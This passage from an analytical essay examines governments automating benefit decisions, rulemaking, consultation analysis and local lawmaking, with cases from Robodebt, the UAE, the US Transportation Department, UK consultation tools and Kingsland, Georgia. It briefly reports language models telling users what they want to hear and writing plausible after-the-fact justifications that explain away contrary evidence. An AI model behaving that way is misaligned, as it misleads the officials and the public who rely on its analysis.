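No tax official exercises judgement over the payment for a typical Austrian birth, just as no official did over a typical Robodebt letter. One difference is that the Austrian register contains the fact on which the law depends, whether a child has been born. Australian law depended on earnings in a particular fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for a longer period. Another difference is that when the records do not settle a case, the Austrian program leaves it open until somebody asks the parents. Robodebt treated silence as agreement and sent a bill, and MiDAS could treat a discrepancy as a lie. On the four-question test, the Austrian payment has a settled criterion, undisputed facts and an aim that few people oppose. Its errors are also easier to reverse, since a family that received nothing can still apply.

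A system that pays quickly can still harm people. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit promptly, based on parents' own estimates, but caused a disaster when it demanded the money back. Automatic payments can do the same damage if an agency later discovers that its records were wrong and recovers the money without hearing the family. Automatic systems may also miss people who are absent from the registers, such as those whose children were born abroad, so agencies need to keep accepting ordinary applications.

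### The United Arab Emirates' agents

The most ambitious plan to take officials out of individual cases comes from the United Arab Emirates. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The state news agency, WAM, said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (*Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI*, 2026). The government would assess ministers and directors general on how fast they adopted the agents.

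In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services and the training of 80,000 federal employees, and told each ministry to form a team under its minister, as Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations* reports. On 25 November it approved a full strategy, which also has a 50% target, but for "models supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A person may still make the decision in an operation that an agent supports, so a ministry could meet the November target while giving agents far less autonomy than the April announcement suggested. The strategy also aims to halve the time operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%, a figure that means little without a baseline.

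At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies will build and run agents. It also reviewed the plan for Mira, an agent that will let people ask for any federal service in their own words. Mira is due to open to the public in March 2027.

Individual emirates, rather than the federal government, ran much of what was already operating in autumn 2026. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes an Abu Dhabi service that renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. In Ajman, an assistant warns businesses before their trade licence expires, arranges a new tenancy contract if they need one and renews the licence. Dubai's water and electricity authority counts 16 of its 21 services as autonomous, including connecting a customer's supply. The federal government had assistants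 for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and a federal laboratory for testing agents opened on 22 October. These accounts come from the government that set the targets and include no error rates.

Most of the services are routine by the standards used here, and several, like Austria's allowance, give people something they want. Omar Al Olama, the minister for artificial intelligence, said in October that officials had examined every federal service and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was too high to consider it for now. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he named passport renewal as a suitable task and drew a "red line" at decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, which no agent may make. Ministers also keep the final say on policy, although they have had 32 AI assistants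 to recommend decisions since September, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes an official at the federal workshop in August who described the principle as "Human leads, AI enables".

The red line is sensible, but it is hard to say which services it covers. A shopkeeper who cannot renew her trade licence may have to close, so the Ajman agent affects livelihoods whenever it fails to renew one. An assistant for tax auditors is harmless if it sorts documents, but could do much more harm if it picks which firms to audit. An easier rule to apply would let an agent grant a request by itself but send every likely refusal to a person. It would let most renewals through and would have stopped Robodebt and MiDAS from acting alone.

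Every federal agent must also connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs its actions and reasoning for continuous audit by people and other AI systems. He said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Neither Australia nor Michigan had anything comparable. A log could reveal a repeated error early if auditors look for patterns across cases. It is less certain that institutions will act on what auditors find, because the government is assessing the heads of those institutions on the speed of adoption. The people who ran Robodebt measured its success by reviews completed and money saved, and their 2016 briefings to the minister left out the problems that staff had reported.

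## Machine-drafted rules and machine-read public comments in government departments

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. Some government departments now use language models to help write the rules. Most of these rules are regulations, which a department issues under powers the legislature has given it.

Suppose a transport department is deciding how often railways must inspect the brakes on freight wagons. Its officials gather evidence on accidents and costs, choose a few options to study, draft a rule, invite public comments, revise the draft and publish their reasons. A language model can do part of the work at every step, but it may then make some of the judgements that officials would otherwise make.

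| Step | What a model can take over | Judgement that may go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Finding and summarising studies and accident reports | Which harms are relevant and which studies to trust |
| Framing options | Listing alternatives, with arguments for and against | Which alternatives deserve serious study |
| Drafting | Writing the rule and its explanation | How to settle details that nobody has discussed |
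| Public comment | Sorting comments into themes and counting them | Which objections matter, however few people raise them |
| Revision | Suggesting changes and answering objections | Whether an objection is good enough to change the rule |
| Giving reasons | Writing the justification | Whether the reasons really support the choice |

### Evidence and options

Models may be most useful early in rulemaking. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the lawyer Jordan Ascher lists tasks they could do well, such as reviewing the policy literature, setting out competing views and arguing against the team's own proposal. An official who has a week might only compare brake inspections every 90 days with inspections every 180. With a model's help, she might also have time to consider sensors that monitor the brakes continuously.

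Ascher would rule out using a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but she would struggle to check a claim that the rule fits all of them. Similarly, an official can open a study that the model cites, but she would have to search the literature herself to find what the model left out.

South Africa's government published a draft National AI Policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April because its reference list included sources that did not exist. According to a lawyer's article for iAfrica, the stated explanation was that nobody had checked citations generated by AI. A revised policy was due to reach the minister by the end of November, and the Cabinet was likely to consider it from March 2027. Anyone can find invented references by looking up the titles, but that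 check won't reveal a relevant study that a model left out.

A model can also slant the options. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had American Democrats and Republicans talk with a language model while they formed opinions on political topics and divided a city's budget between public services. Some used a model the researchers had made liberal or conservative, and others used a neutral one. Those given a biased model moved towards its position whatever their own party, although knowing more about AI seemed to weaken the effect. The effect might be smaller in a ministry, where officials usually know their subject and have colleagues to argue with. But a department that gives everyone the same model exposes all its officials to the same slant, whereas human advisers tend to have different ones.

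The official may also introduce the bias herself. Ascher warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear and, in a long conversation, may start treating a user's assumption as fact. An official who asks why inspections every 180 days are safe will probably get a more reassuring answer than one who asks whether they are. Ascher therefore wants whoever reviews a model's output to see the prompts that produced it.

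### A draft in twenty minutes

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to write regulations, based on department records and interviews with six staff members. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that getting a draft rule from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted it to take 30 days to get from an idea to a complete draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. According to meeting notes, he said the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need even very good ones.

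At the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which a US agency explains a planned rule and invites comments. But one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the binding rules. If so, the draft omitted the rule itself. In the brake example, it would have discussed the importance of safe brakes for several pages without stating how often anyone had to inspect them.

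The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret, because a draft's length has little to do with how much judgement it takes to write. A sentence requiring an inspection every 180 days is short, but choosing the number might take months. Drafting also raises questions that nobody has discussed, such as whether the 180 days include time when a wagon is in storage. A human drafter who notices the gap can ask a colleague, but a model may fill it with something plausible, and a reviewer who reads a smooth sentence may not realise there was a choice to make. The designers of the Dutch student grants software settled vague terms in much the same way, although they knew they were doing it.

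Faster drafting does not speed up careful checking. If a team of lawyers can properly check eight drafts a month, Gemini could write all eight in under three hours at Zerzan's speed. Ascher argues that an agency should use models only as fast as its staff can review the results. The Transportation Department may find this difficult because it lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, after President Trump returned to office.

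Some of the department's staff were alarmed and told ProPublica that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, who had been the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of federal AI use, but four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. Two were sceptical of the department's claim, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

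The department had nevertheless already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on the plan. According to Ascher, the Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and can draft the documents. In July 2025 the Washington Post described an earlier and more ambitious proposal, a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative. It proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. AI would draft all the documents, and attorneys would edit them. A US agency must generally follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, so the proposal would have required a very large number of written justifications.

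### Sorting public comments

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Analysts usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and then note which themes each response mentions. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, uses all the available responses to propose the themes. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns the responses to themes.

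*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of Consult on a live consultation. The Scottish Government had asked how it should regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations replied, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six expert reviewers divided the responses between them and corrected Consult's choice of themes where they disagreed with it. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds. The checks were quick but not obviously careless, because responses that took 20 to 30 seconds to check averaged only 48 words.

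The evaluation measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer finds cost and safety in a response and the tool finds only cost, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The F1 score is then 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

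| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures in Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier evaluation |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The figures for the water commission come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The commission's review of the water industry informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking them. The benefits figures come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions. The evaluation also found that Consult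 was about equally accurate for people with and without disabilities.

In the two later evaluations, Consult apparently agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But the benefits reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which can produce this result by itself. Suppose two reviewers each change Consult's answer for 20% of responses, independently of each other, and never make the same change. Each agrees with Consult 80% of the time, but they agree with each other only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Consult would have the higher agreement rate even if its answers were mediocre and the reviewers were just reluctant to change them. The benefits evaluation also measured agreement between reviewers in a first phase and agreement with Consult in a second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes.

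The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a fairer test of a similar tool. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when compared with the work of people who hadn't seen its answers, and 0.93 when compared with that of reviewers who started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different consultation questions, which may explain some of the gap. A score of 0.75 is respectable, since people often disagree about what a comment means. When the tool had to find the themes itself, it found 124 of the 165 that people had found. About half of the themes it proposed matched none of theirs, though some may have been real themes that people had missed.

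### What the summary leaves out

In Scotland, Consult had trouble with responses that did not fit the list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given". Without this correction, some people who had given an unexpected reason would have been recorded as giving none.

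The officials were partly responsible. They had approved a shortened list of themes, and when they rechecked the responses marked "Other", they often found that Consult's longer original list had covered those responses. They had also used the label for other purposes, such as marking negative responses, and sometimes by mistake. In the benefits evaluation, Consult could not mark a response as outside the list. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses in the main phase, about 3,200, that way.

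Makinson and colleagues concluded that reviewers' corrections had a "negligible" effect on the ranking of themes. That is true of most themes, but in their own example the corrections swapped the top two, which would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked what worried people most. Consult found one theme in 318 responses and another in 277, whereas the reviewers found the first in 250 and the second in 329.

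The ranking is also an imperfect guide to what matters. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number who mention a theme does not show how many members of the public share the concern. One engineer who points out that brake fluid thickens below −30°C may give the department a better reason to change its rule than a thousand people who want safer trains. The benefits evaluation excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses when it compared rankings. The Department for Transport's tool searches separately for rare but potentially important points, which it calls "golden insights". This helps, but the model selects the unusual comments, and officials can easily check only the ones it selects.

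It is uncertain how many comments officials will continue to read. The UK government has promised that officials will always use an interactive dashboard to review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them, but they could do this without reading every response. The Scottish reviewers said they would prefer not to check all the responses, and the Department for Transport made formal checks of the sorting optional so that its staff could concentrate on the themes. However, human analysts sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, while a model can process them all.

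Models can both read and write public comments. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) points out that a detailed comment used to require knowledge and often a lawyer's time. That effort suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. If anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, agencies may start to discount all of them, and people with real expertise will have less reason to write. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet regulations were fabricated.

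This would be a loss, because comments change rules. Broughel cites a survey of 52 US government offices in which almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

### Reasons written after the choice

US law generally requires an agency to explain its rules, a requirement lawyers call reasoned decision-making. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, describes the process under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency proposes a rule, considers and answers the public's comments, and issues a final rule with a detailed justification. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

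An agency could choose a rule and then have a model write the reasons for it. Whether that is lawful depends partly on when the agency publishes those reasons. Under the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot defend the rule later with new ones. A justification written by Gemini would meet this requirement if the agency adopted it and published it with the rule. Human officials also decide first and then ask a lawyer to write the justification, and judges seldom inquire into what the officials were thinking.

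Courts sometimes reject an agency's stated reason as a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested it was contrived. A challenger to a machine-drafted rule would need similar evidence, such as a prompt asking the model to defend a decision officials had already made. The public may not know that an agency used a model, which is one reason Ascher wants advocates to press the Transportation Department to disclose it.

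Ascher's own argument, which doesn't depend on pretext, is that an agency may fail in its duties if its staff merely proofread a model's output. They must confirm for themselves that the reasoning is sound. He cites earlier cases about computer models, in which courts insisted that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". He calls the argument reasonable but untested. It may be difficult to win with, because a court mostly sees the finished text. The court may reject a careless justification for its errors, whoever wrote it, but uphold a polished one even if nobody at the agency thought it through.

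The requirement is useful to an agency even if no one sues. An official who has to explain why inspections every 180 days are safe may discover that the winter accident figures do not support that claim. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law whom Ascher quotes, warns, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A model told to defend the same rule will probably explain away the winter figures. Similarly, if a model drafts replies to 400 objections during revision, all 400 replies may look adequate, whereas an official who could not answer one of the objections might have changed the rule.

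### More capacity, same incentives

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful. He describes bureaucracy as society's system for "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and argues that AI could improve all these functions and make government easier to scrutinise. The British consultation tools are some evidence for his view. They process responses that officials might otherwise only have sampled, and the Scottish reviewers said that Consult left them more time to work out what the responses meant for policy.

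Broughel replies that Caputo considers what agencies can do but not what their officials have reason to do. If officials are no more accountable for results than before, they may use a better tool to produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions. He also doubts that agencies always publish the reasoning they used. Zerzan's remarks fit this worry, since he seemed more interested in the number of rules than in their quality. But one department's plan is weak evidence about government in general, and an agency whose leaders cared about quality could use the same software to find flaws in its drafts.

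In a reply to Broughel, Caputo agrees that officials need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could help create those incentives if Congress, the courts and the public used it to oversee agencies directly. For example, a railway union that could never have afforded to examine 2,000 pages of evidence on brakes might have a model search them for contradictions and take the results to court. An agency that expected this would have good reason to check its own work. But the union's model could test only the evidence and reasons the agency had published, so it might not discover that officials had chosen the 180-day figure before they looked at any of the evidence.

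## Machine-drafted laws and the work of legislators and ministers

When a department writes a bad regulation, the legislature can overrule it by changing the law it is based on. A bad law is harder to correct, because the people who would have to repeal it are usually the ones who passed it. Legislators and their officials now also use language models to write laws. Legislators still cast the votes themselves, but voting is a small part of their work.

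### What legislators do besides voting

Suppose residents of a town complain about leaf blowers. The council first decides whether to put the matter on its agenda. Someone then drafts the text, setting the permitted hours, the noise limit and the fine. Councillors deliberate, perhaps after hearing from gardeners who need the machines for their work. They then vote, and a year later they should exercise oversight by checking whether the streets have become quieter.

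Using a machine to draft laws can affect legislators' work both before and after the vote. In Everett, Washington, a city employee gave ChatGPT a draft ordinance (a local law) on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). A good answer might include a question nobody had thought of, but councillors who work from such a list are less likely to raise questions it leaves out. Later oversight is also harder if nobody knows why a clause was included, because it is then hard to tell whether the clause has worked.

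Software can also shape deliberation without drafting anything. Mableton, a young city in Georgia, loaded decades of zoning history into a system so that, before they vote, officials can see how a similar parcel fared in the 1990s. The city's mayor, Owens (2026), writes in *Mableton is leading AI integration with trust at the center* that such tools retrieve information and do not make decisions. That description is fair, although the choice of which parcels count as similar may influence the vote.

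The vote itself gives less control over the text than one might expect. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, two American political economists, published the standard model of this in 1978. Let m be the outcome the deciding voter likes best, q the outcome if the proposal fails, and x the proposal. The voter accepts x whenever it is closer to m than q is:

|x − m| < |q − m|.

If the deciding councillor would ideally keep data centres 750 feet from homes and the city has no rule, so that q is 0, any distance between 0 and 1,500 feet would pass. If the city already required 700 feet, only proposals between 700 and 800 feet would pass. Whoever writes the first rule on a subject therefore has the most freedom. The model assumes that nobody amends the proposal. Real councillors usually can amend it, but one of them has to notice the number and have a better one in mind.

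### The Kingsland transcripts

Probably the fullest record of a local government legislating with a chatbot comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions that had helped produce laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, gave Hsieh his whole ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

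A city manager is an appointed official who runs the administration for an elected council. Spell also did work that a bigger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, his use of ChatGPT grew from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several chats almost every weekday by the spring of 2025. That November he asked it in one sentence for a policy to comply with Title VI, a federal law against discrimination. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that the council adopted the draft four days later with only the contact details changed. This may have been harmless, because much of a Title VI policy repeats what federal law already requires.

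### Three replies of "yes"

Backflow is water that runs backwards from a building's pipes into the public supply and can contaminate it. Cities make property owners install devices to prevent it. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT, again in one sentence, for a backflow ordinance. ChatGPT replied and offered a fully formatted version, and 40 seconds later Spell answered "yes". It then offered a resolution setting fees and inspection deadlines, followed by a guide for staff and customers. He answered "yes" both times. The conversation took three minutes, according to a column in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word.

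The package included a $50 inspection fee and a $25 annual fee to register each device. Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, told Hsieh that he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. But he did not recognise the $50 fee, and he called the annual charge an error because owners should have paid it only once. Over ten years, an owner would pay $250 to register one device instead of $25.

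ChatGPT had offered the fees as a separate resolution, and Spell had agreed to what looked like one more document. Gaddy may therefore have read the ordinance carefully without seeing the fees. That would be an ordinary paperwork failure. Still, the resolution decided how much property owners should pay towards keeping everyone's water clean, which is a question of value by the test set out earlier. The council had the authority to settle that question, and formally did so, but apparently nobody in Kingsland had chosen the figures first.

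### The data-centre ordinance

In December 2025 Spell heard talk of a possible data centre, which can use a great deal of water and electricity. Kingsland had no standards for them. Spell found rules that staff had proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, pasted them into ChatGPT and asked it to adapt them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced the draft in less than a minute. Before the council voted on 9 March 2026, one member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work". The council passed the ordinance 3–0, with one member absent.

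Little of the ordinance was merely wording, because the city could not have rephrased most of it without changing someone's rights or costs.

| Clause | Wording or value | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| The city's name, headings and layout | Wording | Nothing of substance |
| Preamble | Mostly wording | How the city explained its aims |
| Special permit from 100,000 square feet | Value | Which projects need individual approval |
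| 500 feet from residential land, or 300 across a highway | Value | How close neighbours must live to a large site |
| 65 decibels by day and 55 at night | Value | How much noise they must accept |
| Closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water | Value | How far saving water outweighs builders' costs |
| The city manager may approve another cooling method | Value | Who may grant exceptions |
| Large centres only in light and heavy industrial zones | Value, with a factual error | Where they may go, in a city with no heavy industrial zone |

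The clause on exceptions gave Spell himself a power that Kingsland normally leaves to its planning commission or council. He could use it only if an engineer certified that the other method saved as much water. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he had asked for the power.

Transformer credits ChatGPT with most of the document, including the water and noise standards, but Tom's Hardware traces the cooling rule and the noise limits to the DeKalb draft. Some choices that appear to be ChatGPT's were therefore made by county staff elsewhere in Georgia, who were still revising their work. By June 2026 they had reached a fourth draft, which raised the required distance between homes and data centres from 500 to 750 feet, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (2026). At least a dozen residents spoke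 against that draft, and the county's commissioners unanimously voted it down. Kingsland had already put parts of an early draft into law without holding a similar debate.

### The missing hearing

Eleven days after Kingsland's vote, businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the commander of a nearby naval base urged the city to hold off. In April, Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell that the council had passed the ordinance without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision.

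Later that day, while working on an email to her, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law". He maintains that the city may not have needed a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. The prompt is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of how Kingsland makes laws, since officials softened awkward emails long before they had chatbots.

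Tovey withdrew his request on 4 May. The same day, the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, and Spell apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). ChatGPT had drafted the apology too. A week later, the council rescinded the ordinance 4–0 and refused all data-centre applications for 365 days.

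Machine drafting alone can't be blamed for that moratorium. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown* (2026) reports that Camden County, which includes Kingsland, and several other governments in coastal Georgia also imposed temporary bans in 2026. Most were reacting to how quickly developers were arriving. The council also repealed the ordinance because of the missing hearing. A human drafter could have forgotten the hearing too, though a city lawyer probably would not have.

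Statesboro, another Georgia city, passed its own data-centre ordinance that year after a very different process. Its planning commission unanimously recommended allowing sites of up to 200 acres. Council members and the city's environmental commission then asked for changes, and the final version capped sites at 50 acres, banned the largest type of data centre and required more thorough noise studies. Some members also requested a second public hearing that was not required, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*. The council passed the ordinance by three votes to one, despite outright opposition from some residents. Whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft mattered less in Statesboro because people kept changing it.

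### What human review amounted to

When Hsieh showed Spell evidence that entire ordinances had come from ChatGPT, Spell replied, "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review." He added that the city uses a text as written if it meets his needs without editing. Both statements are defensible, since a superintendent read the water ordinance, a council voted on it, and a good draft may well need no changes.

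Several reviewers can give less protection than one. Suppose three people review a draft with an unwanted clause, and each would catch it half the time if they read carefully. All three would miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If each skims because two others are also checking, and catches it one time in ten, all three would miss it 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 50% for one careful reader. People are more likely to skim a polished text. The councillor who praised the data-centre ordinance didn't know who had written it, and presumably assumed that the author had thought about it. Nobody had told the council that ChatGPT was involved.

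Reviewers also tend to look for mistakes, but many of the choices in a draft are not mistakes. Centralia, a small city in Missouri, passed an ordinance in September 2026 that requires staff to verify the accuracy of anything they generate with AI, according to KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026). Such a check should have caught Kingsland's non-existent industrial zone, but it would not have caught the 500-foot distance, which cannot be accurate or inaccurate until somebody has decided what it is for.

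Spell sometimes could not say who had made a decision in a text, or why. ChatGPT wrote a requirement into an ordinance on small homes that they stand at least 500 feet from existing subdivisions of single-family houses, the same distance required for a large data centre. Spell could not remember whether he or the chatbot had picked the figure. When Hsieh asked the reason for a decision in a resolution that paused apartment building, Spell answered that he would have to ask GPT, according to El País. Asking it would not help much, because a model asked afterwards will give a plausible reason whether or not that reason had anything to do with the original text.

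### What one small city can show

Kingsland shows that a chatbot's choice of a fee can pass through an official, a specialist and an elected council and become law. The transcripts have timestamps, so they are better evidence than anyone's memory of how a text came about. But they do not record phone calls or corridor conversations, and Spell may have discussed some clauses with people without leaving a record.

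They also don't show how common this is. Hsieh found one official willing to hand over everything, and that official may be unusual in how much he used ChatGPT or only in how open he was about it. Spell had a free account, which limited his access to OpenAI's more capable models. A better model might have flagged the missing zone, but it could also have produced drafts that gave him even less reason to stop and think.

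Records from elsewhere also show officials using chatbots widely, though mostly for less serious work. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes thousands of pages of chat logs from cities in Washington state. Most of the uses were mundane, such as fixing a spreadsheet or making an email friendlier, but some staff asked for feedback on policy or summaries of legislation. State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated documents, but none of the records the reporters reviewed had one. San Jose, California, tells its employees to cite and record their use of generative AI and holds them responsible for the result, according to the city's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines*.

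The transcripts also don't show what officials would have done without ChatGPT. Small cities borrowed each other's ordinances before it existed, and Spell might have copied DeKalb's text by hand, including the heavy industrial zone, though he would at least have had to read the text to change the names.

### Secret drafts and declared ones

The best-known earlier case was even more secretive. In October 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill to stop the city charging people for replacing stolen water meters. He presented it to his colleagues unchanged, without telling them where it came from, according to Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*. Slashdot's *Brazilian City Enacts an Ordinance That Was Secretly Written By ChatGPT*, an extract from the same report, adds that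 all 36 members of the council approved it. Rosário said they would never have put it to a vote if they had known, and that it would be unfair to the public to lose a good law because ChatGPT wrote it.

Rosário deceived his colleagues, whereas Spell merely didn't mention the chatbot. But Rosário had made the main decision himself. He specified in his prompt, which the South China Morning Post reprinted, that the water department must not charge the owner for a new meter after a theft. Kingsland's water ordinance began with a request that did not specify the fees. A council that wants to keep making its own decisions should probably worry more about Kingsland, even though Porto Alegre is the clearer case of dishonesty.

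In late 2025 the Canadian province of Alberta announced in advance that AI would write a first draft of its Alberta Whisky Act, a law on what producers may sell as Alberta whisky, and that government lawyers would review the result. The bill is a sensible choice for a trial because its subject is narrow and a mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm. For the same reason, it is a poor test of how carefully lawyers would review machine drafts once they became routine. Lawyers who know that journalists will look for errors in a short bill will read it more closely than they would read their twentieth machine draft in a busy season. They are also better placed to find a contradiction with another statute than to question how strict the standard for whisky should be.

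Some parliaments use software for tasks other than drafting bills. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a system called Ulysses to sort legislative documents and citizens' comments on bills. In 2025, Italy's lower house presented a set of tools that includes one for research and one that helps deputies write amendments. An amendment tool could strengthen legislators against whoever wrote the bill. In the Romer and Rosenthal model, the drafter's freedom depends on nobody offering an alternative. A deputy without staff can now produce one in an afternoon, though she still has to notice which clause needs changing. If every deputy uses the tool, the chamber may also face more amendments than it can debate.

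The United Arab Emirates wants software to help set its legislative agenda. In April 2025 its Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a single map of federal and local laws, linked to court rulings and public services. The system is meant to track the effects of laws from day to day and suggest changes, and the government expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Regular checks on whether laws work would be an improvement on most countries, where parliaments seldom review the laws they have passed. But a system can suggest changes based only on effects that somebody measures. If it records how long companies wait for a permit but not how often their workers are injured, it will tend to flag laws that delay companies and overlook laws that fail to protect workers. The country's Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, is mainly advisory, so few people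 outside the executive could insist on measuring something else.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, a software "minister". The state's information technology agency had built Diella as an assistant for the government's online services. Rama claimed that it would take over decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and make the tenders free of corruption.

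A minister normally answers to parliament, which can question her and force her out. These powers mean little against a program, so the claim raised the question of whom legislators should hold responsible for a bad contract. Rama later said that the government had not delegated final decisions to Diella. In September 2026 a minister said that AI was to be introduced into procurement by the following autumn, which suggests that Diella was not deciding any tenders a year after its appointment.

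Even a working Diella might not have stopped corruption, because people can rig a tender before anyone scores a bid. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes how an employee of a city in Washington state asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would favour one software company and exclude another "without explicitly saying so". Some of the output appeared word for word in the published requirements, and even an impartial program would have scored the bids against them. The favoured company won the $2.7 million contract with a bid $1 million higher than the runner-up's. It is unclear whether the wording affected the result, and the city opened an investigation.

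Somebody also has to build and maintain the program. Albanian prosecutors have brought a case against leaders of the agency that created Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case does not show that anyone tampered with the software, but it weakens the idea that a government can escape corrupt officials by handing their decisions to a system that other officials control.

### Staff, lobbyists and chatbots

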